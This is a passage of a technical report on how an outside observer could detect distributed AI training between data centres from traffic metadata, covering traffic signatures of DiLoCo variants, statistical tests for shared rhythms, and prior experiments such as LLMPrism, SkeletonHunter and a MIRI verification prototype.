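Data-parallel training should show *two-way symmetry*, with each site sending as much as it receives. This is one of the more useful features because many other bulk transfers, such as backups, run mostly one way. The symmetry also holds for DiLoCo and its streaming version. Pipeline traffic balances only over a whole step, because the forward pass sends data one way and the backward pass sends it the other. Reinforcement learning split across separate sites does not show this symmetry at all.

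The *volume should stay constant* from one exchange to the next, because the number of parameters and the precision normally don't change during a run. The best public evidence for this comes from inside single clusters. In *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined a real trace from 256 chips training an 18-billion-parameter model. Data flows competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns, and flow rates were stable 98.82% of the time. They expect much less repetition on public clouds, where many customers share the network. An observer of a busy link between sites may also see less repetition.

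Constant volume can be hard to recognise in flow records. Training software often divides one exchange among several connections. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 4-gigabyte gradient sent as four one-gigabyte chunks, each in its own flow. The observer has to add up these flows before comparing the total with a prediction. If fragments differ in size, the volume repeats once per full cycle of fragments instead of at every burst. Methods that send a value only once it has changed enough may not keep the volume constant at all.

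A *steady rhythm* comes from the way the software schedules exchanges. In Streaming DiLoCo, the developer fixes the schedule before training begins, but sets it in training steps rather than seconds. The rhythm therefore slows if steps take longer, for example because the operator has increased the batch size. An observer should expect long stretches at one interval, with occasional changes that appear at both sites.

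The two sites don't have to be exactly in step. Douillard and colleagues tested a version in which both sites send at the same step but apply the result at different steps, and performance held up well with a delay of up to five steps. In the worked example, the sites could then differ by up to 50 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo allows even looser timing, and an operator whose chips also serve customers might postpone exchanges at busy times.

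Training traffic should also *persist for weeks*. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, which would last 27 days at ten seconds each. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, an observer would have about 2,350 bursts to analyse, or 47,000 if each update were split into 20 fragments. Each site would send about 790 terabytes in total. The traffic at a single site may not persist, even if the run continues. The Google team tested Decoupled DiLoCo with extra groups of chips that joined and left to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. A site that took part only at night would show a daily pattern, as many ordinary scheduled jobs do.

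*Joint pauses* are potentially the most informative feature, because nobody plans them. If a machine fails at site A during ordinary data-parallel training, site B can't finish its step either, and traffic stops in both directions. This would happen often in large runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 150,000 chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every three and a half minutes. Conventional training that stops for every failure would run only 72% of the time. The simulation uses a harsh failure rate, and many systems can drop the broken machines and resume quickly, so real pauses may be rarer and shorter.

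With the original DiLoCo, a pause at one site doesn't show up in the traffic until the next exchange. Suppose site A stops for 300 seconds halfway between two exchanges. Site B finishes its own steps and then waits, so the next burst and every one after it come 300 seconds late at both sites. A backup that runs by the clock would return to its old timetable after an interruption, so a lasting shift at both sites is better evidence of a shared job than a single missed burst.

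Decoupled DiLoCo largely removes this feature by design. In the same simulation with two groups of chips, at least one group was working nearly 100% of the time. Joint pauses can also occur without joint training, since a disturbance on a shared electricity grid could interrupt two unrelated jobs at once. A paper on power use quoted in *multicluster training* describes large jobs that fill several data centres on the same grid.

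| Scheme | Two-way symmetry | Constant volume | Steady rhythm | Joint pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, every step | Yes | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, almost at once |
| DiLoCo | Yes | Yes | Yes, over minutes or longer | Yes, at the next exchange |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Yes | Over a full cycle of fragments | Yes, if the link has spare capacity | Yes, within a few steps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Yes, between each site and the synchroniser | Over a full cycle of fragments | Approximate | Mostly no |
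| Pipeline across sites | Over a whole step | Yes, per step | Nearly continuous | Yes, almost at once |
| Reinforcement learning with separate sites | No | Only for the parameters sent out | Often irregular | Partial and delayed |

An observer who required all of these features would miss several realistic kinds of joint training. For example, the absence of joint pauses is strong evidence against ordinary data-parallel training but very weak evidence against Decoupled DiLoCo.

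### Real runs and links

Public information about real runs allows rough checks of the arithmetic. For INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters, at one byte per value, the formula predicts that each participant sent 10 to 20 gigabytes per exchange, depending on how many took part. Each exchange lasted seven minutes, which implies 190 to 380 megabits per second, a believable speed for machines connected over the internet. The 38 minutes between exchanges covered 100 steps, or about 23 seconds per step.

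*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If the run used 24 fragments and two bytes per value, each fragment was about one gigabyte and took between 1.6 and 4 seconds to send. If a step took only a few seconds, these transfers would fill much of the available time, and the traffic would show little rhythm. The paper describes this bandwidth as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres, so a run like this wouldn't require new cables that an observer might notice. In Google's simulation of training across eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 198.

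Meta uses far faster links. The infrastructure that Li and colleagues describe connects more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, and 11.3% of network traffic crosses between buildings. Meta divides the parameters among the machines, so the machines have to fetch parameters from one another for the calculation and combine gradients afterwards. The software does this layer by layer while the chips are computing, which spreads the exchange out within each step. An observer with a precise tap would probably see long swells of traffic in each step instead of one sharp burst at the end.

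The volume can also differ from what the simple formula predicts. Fetching the parameters once and combining the gradients once moves as much data as an all-reduce, but some configurations fetch the parameters twice, which raises the total by half. For longer distances, Li and colleagues consider keeping a full set of parameters in each building, so that only gradients travel between buildings. Their paper doesn't report how many bytes cross those links per step, so it can't be used to check a prediction of Meta's traffic.

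Distance alone doesn't force developers to exchange updates less often. According to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*, Oracle and Nvidia trained language models across data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and reported that the system kept more than 96% of its expected speed. They first combined gradients within each data centre, then sent the results between data centres in chunks. The volume formula assumes this arrangement, although chunking spreads out the burst.

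Fast links between sites are now also a commercial product. In July 2026, WhiteFiber (2026), which rents out AI chips, announced a test link of 111.2 terabits per second over 83 kilometres of dark fibre. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the commercial version, launched in October, offers 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of fibre. Both sites are in Georgia, according to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. A signal takes 0.9 milliseconds to make the round trip, which is negligible beside a ten-second training step.

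If the 136 terabits per second are available in each direction, the link could carry the worked example's full 1.34 terabytes in about 0.08 seconds. Exchanging gradients at every step would use less than 1% of its capacity, so a customer would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of low-communication training. The bursts might be very short, or the software might spread them over the step as Meta's does. In its announcement, WhiteFiber doesn't say which models customers train on the link. The same fibre also carries storage traffic, according to StorageReview, so an outside observer would first have to separate that from the traffic between chips.

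## Testing two traffic records for a shared rhythm

An observer with traffic records from two sites can test whether their bursts follow a shared rhythm. The observer puts both records on one clock, corrects for signal travel time, subtracts the daily and weekly cycles, measures how closely the records move together at a range of time offsets, and then checks the agreement at the suspected cadence. These methods are standard in fields such as climate research and neuroscience, where researchers have found that unrelated records can easily appear to match.

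Most of the examples below use the low-communication run described earlier, in which each site sends 336 gigabytes in a burst of about 107 seconds, once every 1,000 seconds, for 27 days.

### Preparing the records

Light needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, so if the route from A to B is L kilometres long and B's clock is ahead of A's by e, a packet that leaves A at time t on A's clock arrives at this time on B's clock:

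t + (5 microseconds × L) + e

On a 1,000-kilometre route, with B's clock 20 milliseconds fast, a packet that takes 5 milliseconds to travel from A to B appears to take 25. The observer can't tell how much of this is delay in the fibre and how much is clock error. Timing a packet from B to A separates the two, because the clock error then has the opposite sign. That packet appears to take 5 − 20 = −15 milliseconds, as if it had arrived before it left. Half the sum of the two figures is the true delay, 5 milliseconds, and half the difference is the clock error, 20 milliseconds. This works only if the routes in both directions are the same length. Repeating the measurement at the end of the record shows whether the clocks have drifted.

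Such precision matters only for records from taps. Five-minute counters have imprecise timestamps, according to *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024), so a few milliseconds make no difference. The timing of the readings matters more. If the equipment reads A's counter on the hour and B's two minutes later, the same burst can fall into different readings.

The observer then subtracts from each reading the average of all readings at the same time of the week. Without this step, two sites that serve customers in the same time zone would match because people sleep at night. The subtraction also removes any rhythm that repeats exactly from week to week. For example, a perfectly regular 600-second cycle would disappear because it fits into a week exactly 1,008 times. This is a small loss, since a rhythm tied that closely to the clock probably comes from a timetable,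 whereas training software goes by the number of steps completed. Most of a 1,000-second cycle survives because it doesn't fit into a week a whole number of times.

### Cross-correlation

Cross-correlation measures how closely two series move together when one of them is offset in time. If x is A's traffic, y is B's, and τ is the offset, then

r(τ) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_{t+τ} − ȳ) / (n × s_x × s_y)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, s_x and s_y the standard deviations, and n the number of readings that overlap. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is high when B's traffic tends to be above its average τ seconds after A's is above its own.

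The observer has to try a range of offsets because a real link may not show up at zero offset. In *Magnitude-squared coherence*, Dodson-Robinson, Ramirez Delgado and colleagues (2022) simulated two measurements of a star that shared a 25-day rotation, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Plotting one against the other showed no relationship, but the cross-correlation rose and fell with a 25-day period. Similarly, if B's traffic bursts come 100 seconds after A's in a 1,000-second cycle, the cross-correlation would peak at an offset of 100 seconds, and again at 1,100 and −900.

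A high peak means little by itself. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a result were many millions to one, but the figures correlated only because both fell over the period. Yule explained that the test treats each year as independent, when each year resembles the last. Two slow waves can be uncorrelated over a full cycle, but a short piece of each is almost a straight line, so the two pieces correlate at nearly 1 or −1. Six hours of traffic from two sites on a weekday morning could easily correlate strongly for the same reason.

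Longer records don't always solve the problem. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Even with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83.

### How many readings the record is really worth

Statisticians express this loss of information as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent readings that would give an equally reliable correlation. The simplest formula applies to two unrelated *first-order autoregressive* series, in which each reading is a fixed fraction of the one before plus fresh noise:

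n_eff = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a and b are the *lag-one autocorrelations*, the correlation of each series with itself one reading later. A day of five-minute readings gives n = 288. If a and b are both 0.95, then ab is 0.9025 and n_eff is 288 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 15. With 288 independent readings, a correlation beyond about 0.12 in either direction would pass the usual 5% test. With 15, the correlation has to exceed about 0.51. An observer who found a correlation of 0.4 and used the uncorrected threshold would report a very strong match, even though unrelated traffic could quite easily have produced it.

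Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that the uncorrected test can fail badly on real data. They compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. About six regions should have passed a 5% test by chance, but 40 passed without a correction. Three passed with their own correction, which is more general than the formula above.

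The simple formula is also wrong for training traffic, because a series with a rhythm comes back into agreement with itself every cycle. A more general version, which Afyouni and colleagues trace to work from the 1940s, divides n by a sum over every offset k:

n_eff = n / Σ ρ_x(k) ρ_y(k)

where ρ_x(k) and ρ_y(k) are the autocorrelations at offset k. If both series are perfectly regular and have the same period, this sum grows as fast as the record does. For two pure sine waves, with the sum limited to the length of the record, the effective sample size stays at about two, whether the record covers a day or a year.

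A steady rhythm helps an observer recognise training at one site, but it is almost worthless as evidence that two sites are linked, because any two regular rhythms with the same period will match perfectly at some time offset. Irregularities that appear in both records, such as a late burst or a pause, are more useful evidence.

### Comparing the match with shifted copies

The record itself is a safer benchmark than any formula. If A and B are in step, their traffic should match better at the correct alignment than when the observer shifts B's record earlier or later. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, turned this comparison into a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently proved the same result.

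The observer takes the middle part of A's record and measures its correlation with B's record at the correct alignment. The next step is to slide B's record by one reading at a time, up to N readings each way, and measure again at each position. If m is the number of positions, including the correct one, where the correlation is at least as high as at the correct alignment, the test value is

u = m / (N + 1)

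If the records are unrelated, u is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With N = 19, u is 1/20 only if the correct alignment scores higher than all 38 others.

Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can give a higher correlation than every other position within 19 steps on either side. If the records are unrelated, the correct alignment is no more likely to be that position than any other, so its chance is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though neighbouring positions give nearly the same correlation, which makes the ordinary test unreliable.

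Sliding the record works better than shuffling the readings, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that caused the problem and makes chance matches look rarer than they are. A common shortcut wraps the end of the record round to the beginning, which joins readings that were not consecutive. Yuan and Shou tried several methods on pairs of unrelated simulated series. On series that met the shift test's conditions, the shift test never exceeded its 5% false-alarm rate, while every other method did so on at least one kind of series. In some of their other simulations, the shift test missed more real links than other methods did.

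The guarantee depends on B's record being *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A daily cycle left in the traffic breaks this condition, as does a run that begins halfway through the record. If two unrelated runs start in the same week, their busy periods line up in the unshifted records, and most shifts misalign them. This makes one coincidence, the shared starting date, look like a match across the whole record. Yuan and Shou handle a fixed trend by removing it, shifting what remains and adding the trend back. This might work for a stable daily cycle, but an unpredictable starting date is harder to correct for.

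Another way to deal with the daily cycle is to compare A's traffic on one day with B's traffic at the same hours on other days. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, prefer this type of benchmark, built from real but mismatched segments, for comparing brain recordings with speech. For traffic, the length of the run limits the test. A 27-day record allows only 13 whole-day shifts on either side of a central day, so the lowest possible u is 1/14, or about 7%.

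The test can also miss a real link if the rhythm is too regular. Ten five-minute readings cover 3,000 seconds, which is exactly three cycles of the example run. If the rhythm is perfectly steady, sliding B's record by ten readings in either direction gives the same correlation as leaving it in place. Three positions tie for the highest correlation, so u is 3/20, or 15%. Testing a wider range of shifts would only add more ties.

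Finally, the observer mustn't search for the offset with the highest correlation and then test it on the same data. Yuan and Shou warn that this would always produce a match. An observer who names five plausible offsets in advance must test each at the 1% level, which requires N to be at least 99. Choosing the offset from the first half of the record and testing it on the second is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because two steady but unrelated rhythms keep the same offset in both halves. Testing many pairs of sites requires a further correction.

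### Coherence at the suspected cadence

Cross-correlation mixes fast and slow changes together. *Coherence* measures agreement at one frequency at a time, so an observer who suspects a 1,000-second cadence can look at 0.001 cycles per second and ignore everything else. It is defined as

C(f) = |S_xy(f)|² / (S_xx(f) × S_yy(f))

The observer cuts both records into K segments and uses a Fourier transform to break each segment into waves of different frequencies. S_xx(f) and S_yy(f) are the average strengths of the waves at frequency f in the two records. S_xy(f), the *cross-spectrum*, is an average that also accounts for the timing difference between the two records' waves. If that difference is the same in every segment, the segments' contributions add up and C(f) approaches 1. If the difference varies at random, the contributions largely cancel and C(f) is close to 0.

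With only one segment there is nothing to cancel, and the result is always exactly 1. Dodson-Robinson and colleagues call this a trap for the unwary. They also give the threshold that unrelated noise exceeds with probability α:

1 − α^(1/(K − 1))

If the observer divides the 27-day record into day-long segments, the 5% threshold is about 0.11. With three segments it would be 0.78.

A high coherence value can be misleading. Holm (2015), in *Prudence in estimating coherence between planetary, solar and climate oscillations*, examined earlier claims that the Sun's movement around the solar system's centre of mass affects temperatures on Earth. Holm found a coherence above 0.9 at a period of about 60 years. But the data covered only about 160 years, equivalent to fewer than two independent segments at the resolution required, and the result wasn't statistically significant. The size of the peak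 also depended on how the long-term warming trend was removed. An observer comparing traffic records should likewise be wary of a match that depends on one way of subtracting the weekly cycle.

Holm adds that the standard threshold assumes noise without any pattern, so periodic data exceed it too easily. If two sites each run an unrelated job every 1,000 seconds by the clock, the timing difference between them will be the same in every segment, and their coherence will be close to 1. Recalculating the coherence with shifted copies of B's record gives a better benchmark, but this comparison also fails when the rhythms are perfectly regular.

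Filtering both records to keep only changes near the suspected cadence almost guarantees a high correlation between them. Such a narrow band leaves little more than a sine wave in each record, and two sine waves can differ only in size and timing. Geirnaert and colleagues filtered the loudness of recorded speech to a band from 1 to 1.1 cycles per second. The result carried hardly any information about the speech, yet its correlation with listeners' brain activity was among the highest of the eight features they tested.

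### Cycles too fast for the counters

A record needs more than two readings per cycle, so five-minute counters show the 1,000-second cadence but flatten a 10-second one.

Cycles slightly too fast for the counters cause more trouble because they can appear as slower cycles that don't exist, an effect called *aliasing*. Suppose site A runs a short job every 290.3 seconds and site B runs an unrelated one every 310.3 seconds. Most five-minute readings at each site contain one burst, but every 30th reading contains two at site A and none at site B. Both records therefore show a disturbance every two and a half hours, and a coherence test at that period would show a strong match between the two jobs.

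A second set of readings at a different interval can expose the error. With four-minute readings, A's job would appear to repeat about every 23 minutes, while a genuine two-and-a-half-hour cycle would still appear as two and a half hours. With only one set, it may be impossible to recover the original rhythm. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (2021) examined the monitoring systems of a large cloud provider and found that about 11% of the measurements appeared to be too infrequent for the signal. Its method for finding the required measurement rate wasn't reliable once aliasing had occurred.

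### When the cadence wanders

Exchanges in real training runs aren't perfectly regular, because they follow training steps, which vary in length. Suppose that each 1,000-second interval in the example is off by about 10 seconds at random. These errors accumulate, so after 100 exchanges the bursts have typically drifted about 100 seconds from their original timetable, roughly the length of one burst. By the end of the 27 days, they have drifted about 485 seconds, or nearly half a cycle.

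A change in the interval weakens any test at a fixed frequency. If a larger batch lengthens the interval from 1,000 to 1,050 seconds, the frequency drops by about 0.00005 cycles per second. Day-long segments can separate frequencies about 0.00001 cycles per second apart, so the rhythm moves well outside the band the observer is testing. Noise then dominates that band and the coherence falls, even if the sites are still in step. Holm saw a similar effect in the temperature data, where a cycle of around 20 years changed length over time and blurred the estimate.

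Shorter segments have wider frequency bands, so the rhythm can drift further and stay within one band. With six-hour segments, a band would be roughly wide enough to cover the change in period from 1,000 to 1,050 seconds, but each segment would contain only 72 five-minute readings. Dodson-Robinson and colleagues recommend at least 100 readings per segment and treat 50 as the absolute minimum.

If the records can time each burst to within a few seconds, the observer can avoid the problem by listing the gaps between successive bursts at each site and correlating the two lists. In a joint run, a gap of 1,013 seconds at A should match a gap of about 1,013 seconds at B. The regular part of the rhythm is the same for every gap, so the correlation depends only on the irregularities. If these are independent from one gap to the next, the 27-day run provides more than 2,300 useful observations, and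 a correlation of about 0.04 would pass the 5% test. Slow changes in the gaps would leave fewer useful observations, so the observer should still use the shift test. The correlation would also be weaker in a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo, where each site computes at its own speed.

Wandering causes problems but also helps the observer, because two separate runs would wander independently and gradually drift apart, while two halves of one run would stay together. Even without random errors, small differences in speed add up. If A exchanges data every 1,000 seconds and an unrelated run at B does so every 1,001, bursts that begin together will stop overlapping after about 30 hours and coincide again after nearly 12 days. The sites could therefore look synchronised in a record of a few hours, but a month-long record would show that they aren't.

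### Which traffic the observer is comparing

The meaning of a strong match depends on which traffic the observer compares. If site A sends data to site B over a private link, the bytes that leave A must arrive at B, apart from small losses and differences in how the equipment counts overhead. The two counts will match almost perfectly whether the data are gradients, backups or films, so the match proves only that the sites communicate. Comparing the counts is still a useful check on the records, because a poor match suggests that the clocks are wrong or that some traffic takes another route.

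Comparing what A sends to B with what B sends to A seems more informative, since those amounts need not agree, but a one-way backup can also show a nearly perfect correlation between the two directions. Reliable transfer usually requires the receiver to send back short acknowledgements, which closely follow the timing of the data but might amount to 2% of its volume or less. Correlation ignores that difference in scale, so the observer also has to compare the volumes and look for the two-way symmetry that data-parallel training should produce.

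Often the observer sees only traffic between each site and other places. If A's traffic with the rest of the world matches B's and the match passes the shift test, the two records are probably not independent. Yuan and Shou cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two dependent quantities must be causally related, so either one affects the other or both have a common cause. The test can't distinguish between these cases. The common cause might be a central synchroniser that serves a joint training run, or a software supplier that sends both sites an update at the same moment.

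### What a consistent lag adds

A lag that stays the same for weeks makes coincidence less likely, provided that the cadence varies enough for unrelated runs to drift out of step. It can also rule out some explanations, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose A and B are 1,000 kilometres apart by fibre, and B's bursts always begin 3.5 milliseconds after A's. A signal from A would take 5 milliseconds to reach B by fibre, so the start of A's burst can't have triggered B's. A third location could have triggered both. If it is 200 kilometres from A and 900 from B, its request reaches A after 1 millisecond and B after 4.5, which produces the same lag even if A and B never exchange data. Only a tap with well-aligned clocks could measure such a small difference.

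A lag of several seconds has more possible explanations. B may be responding to A, both may be responding to something else at different speeds, or somebody may have scheduled B's job to start 30 seconds after A's. When the bursts repeat at a regular interval, even their order is uncertain. If the interval is 1,000 seconds, B's bursts could equally be 100 seconds behind A's or 900 seconds ahead of them.

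Delays can show which site depends on the other. If a late burst at A is always followed by a late burst at B, but delays at B never affect A, then B probably depends on A. Delays that spread in both directions, as they do in ordinary data-parallel training and the original DiLoCo, would fit joint training better than a one-way transfer. But two databases that wait for each other's confirmation before continuing would also delay each other, possibly with an equally steady lag.

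## What experiments have recovered from traffic metadata

Researchers have recovered a lot about training runs from traffic metadata, but nearly always by using information that an outside observer of two sites wouldn't have. Some already knew that the machines were training models, and others had labelled examples of the traffic they wanted to recognise. How well their results apply to encrypted traffic between two sites depends on how much they relied on that information.

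### Reconstructing jobs inside a training platform

The most detailed reconstruction comes from a commercial cloud. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud have run since October 2024 on a platform where customers train language models. Customers don't tell the provider how they have set up their jobs, so when a job slows down, the provider's engineers have to work out what the chips are doing from the network switches' flow records.

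The system first groups chips that communicate. If chip 1 exchanges data with chip 2, and chip 2 with chip 3, all three go into one group. This misses some connections, because chips in the same server exchange data over internal links that don't pass through the switches. A job on two servers might therefore appear as eight separate pairs, each with one chip from each server. The system then uses a map of which chips are in which server to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It identified 19 jobs from one minute of records on 2,880 chips, and the researchers checked these by hand with the customers.

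The system then divides the traffic between each pair of chips into training steps. Transfers within a step are close together, with longer gaps between steps. The system uses a statistical method called *change-point detection* to calculate the probability that the spacing has just changed, and marks a new step when this probability exceeds 95%.

Flow sizes show what kind of exchange each pair is making. In pipeline parallelism, a chip passes on the same amount of data each time, so all the flows in a step are the same size. Data-parallel exchanges are larger, and the software usually splits them into flows of several sizes. The system counts the distinct sizes in each step and finds the most common count for each pair. If that count is one, it classifies the pair as pipeline-parallel, and otherwise as data-parallel.

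Some data-parallel pairs look like pipeline pairs by this measure, but the system can correct these errors using the other pairs in the group. If chip 1 shares gradients with chip 2, and chip 2 with chip 3, then chips 1 and 3 must belong to the same data-parallel group. With this correction, the system classified every pair correctly from one minute of records in five jobs of 1,024 chips each. Without it, accuracy was 96% after one minute and 99.6% after ten. For one 1,024-chip job, the reconstructed timeline matched the training software's logs to within 0.3%.

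These results are impressive, but everyone involved knew the platform was running training. All five jobs in the accuracy test were training jobs, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would mistake a database or a backup for training.

The grouping method depends on the same knowledge, since it assigns any two chips that exchange data to one training job. If an observer applied it to two sites behind a pair of IPsec gateways, the records would contain only the two gateway addresses, and the method would always assign both sites to one job. Classifying exchanges by flow size would also fail, because the tunnel merges the flows. Step detection is more likely to work across sites, since it needs only the transfer times, but Jiang and colleagues tested it on separate flows between known chips, not on a merged stream.

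### Matching rhythms within a known job

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Alibaba Cloud grouped network cards by the rhythm of their traffic, using each card's average speed in every second. They wanted to monitor the connections that each customer's training job relied on without testing every possible connection. A training step on this platform typically takes about 30 seconds, so each cycle contains about 30 readings.

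Chips that hold the same part of the model in different data-parallel copies do the same work at the same time, so their traffic bursts follow the same pattern. The system applies a Fourier transform to short stretches of each card's traffic record and groups cards with similar results. It also works out the order of pipeline stages from small time offsets, because bursts from the first stage come slightly before those from the second.

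The method uses the provider's existing knowledge of which machines and how many chips belonged to each job, so it sorts the members of a known job into groups and doesn't have to decide whether two sets of machines share a job. It keeps the groups about equal in size, requires the group size to divide the total number of cards evenly, and never puts two cards from the same server in one group. Two customers who trained the same kind of model on the same kind of chips might produce very similar traffic rhythms, and the study doesn't estimate how often the method would confuse them.

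The system's reported precision of 98.2% and recall of 99.3% are for detecting network faults, not for grouping cards. Liu and colleagues warn that the grouping may be wrong for unusual workloads, such as when a customer rents a cluster only to debug communication software.

Their records show that even one-second averages can hide short bursts of traffic. The graph of one job's traffic peaks at about 15 gigabits per second, although the cards were briefly sending at close to full speed. The bursts lasted less than a second, so each reading averaged a burst with the idle time around it.

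### A two-node test of training against other work

In July 2026, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a prototype that tested whether traffic volume can distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model). *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes two servers rented from Microsoft's cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets that crossed the link while the researchers ran one workload at a time.

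The training runs used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The inference runs used a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator.

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB/s, continuous |
| Low-communication training | None most of the time, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
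| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Short video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Loading a model before inference | A brief spike above 1 MB/s |

Ordinary training moved more than 100,000 times as much data between the nodes as text generation did. A limit of 1 megabyte per second easily separated the two. But image generation came fairly close to that limit at only one image every two seconds, and a busier service might well have crossed it.

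The continuous 2 gigabytes per second is partly a product of the measurement. In each training step, the chips exchange gradients in bursts that last milliseconds, but the monitor recorded its counters only once every 15 seconds. Each reading therefore averaged many bursts and the pauses between them, so the graph shows a flat line with no trace of the individual steps. The link can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second, so if the bursts ran at full speed, it was busy only about 16% of the time.

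The rhythm was visible again in the low-communication run, which used DiLoCo and exchanged data between nodes every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and regular spikes replaced the continuous stream. The researchers' alert still flagged the run because the spikes were far above 1 megabyte per second.

There were probably few spikes. With two nodes, each exchange of an 8-billion-parameter model moves 16 gigabytes in each direction at two bytes per value, or 32 at four bytes, so a total of 100 gigabytes is about six exchanges at most. That is enough to distinguish the run from text generation, but far too few to test whether two records share an irregular rhythm.

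Loading a model for inference also exceeded the limit, although it is a routine part of serving customers. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per value, which is more than the low-communication run exchanged in total. The researchers suggest exempting infrequent bursts, but low-communication training also consists of infrequent bursts, so the exemption would have to be narrow. They point out that loading sends data in only one direction, while training sends it in both. They also suggest that the verifier check a model on a trusted server before it enters the cluster.

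Encryption would have made little difference to this experiment, since the monitor only counted bytes and packets. The prototype differs from the cross-site case mainly in that the researchers compared training only with a few kinds of inference, none of which needs much traffic between nodes once the model has loaded. They didn't test the backups and dataset copies that data centres also send one another. They note that production inference often spreads one model over dozens of chips on many servers, which could produce more traffic than their tests did. The operator could also falsify the counts, because the counters ran on its own machines.

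A smaller experiment supports the volume formula given earlier. For *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Camilli trained a small language model on two and then four emulated nodes and captured their packets. The traffic was proportional to the number of bytes per value and grew linearly with the number of nodes. The formula predicts this, because K nodes together send 2(K − 1) gradients per exchange. All the nodes ran on one physical server, so the experiment tests the arithmetic but not whether an outsider could recognise the traffic.

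### Recognising the phases of federated learning

*Federated learning* trains one model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. A server sends out the current model, each device trains it on its own data and returns its changes, and the server combines them. The pattern resembles low-communication training through a central synchroniser, but the models are usually much smaller.

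Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, recorded traffic between a server and two clients, all small Nvidia computers on one local network. They divided the records into short windows and calculated features such as bytes sent, transfer speed and the ratio of uploads to downloads. They then trained a program on labelled windows to recognise what the devices were doing.

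On this tiny network, the program distinguished learning from inference with 100% accuracy. It also sorted learning into four phases (downloading the model, training it, uploading the changes and evaluating the result) with 95.9% accuracy. Almost all the errors were mix-ups between downloading and evaluation, and the program missed about 11% of downloads. The researchers explain that a small download can resemble an evaluation exchange in size and timing.

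The perfect score for telling learning from inference comes from a narrow test. All the inference traffic came from one image-recognition model and the learning traffic from two others, so the program may partly have learned to recognise that one model. Oyaniyi and colleagues attribute the score to a natural difference between the two activities. They also report an accuracy above 97% when the clients didn't work in step, but their counts for that test include 836 correct detections of downloads and 836 false ones, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

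In an earlier experiment, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to identify whether a model was a convolutional network, which is common in image recognition, or a recurrent network, which processes sequences. They ran the server and all the clients on a single computer, sometimes with web browsing in the background. Their best classifier identified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others made one mistake each.

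A perfect score on 23 recordings is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The two kinds of model also trained on different data, so the classifier may have detected something other than the type of model. Shuvo and Hossain think the classifier probably fitted the recordings too closely, and note that it assumes only one kind of model is training at a time.

In both studies, the researchers could label their recordings because they ran the training themselves. To build a similar classifier for cross-site training, an observer would need labelled recordings of real runs from the operators. Laboratory recordings of small models would be a poor substitute because exchanges between data centres are thousands of times larger and share links with other traffic.

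### Matching encrypted streams in Tor

Researchers have tested the matching of encrypted streams by timing most thoroughly on Tor. Tor sends a user's traffic through a chain of relays, usually three, and changes the encryption at each one. The encrypted contents therefore look different when they leave the network, but the timing and sizes of the packets still carry traces of the original pattern. An observer who records traffic at both ends can try to match incoming streams to outgoing ones, a technique called *flow correlation*. An observer of two sites would face a similar task if traffic between the sites passed through an intermediary that hid their connection.

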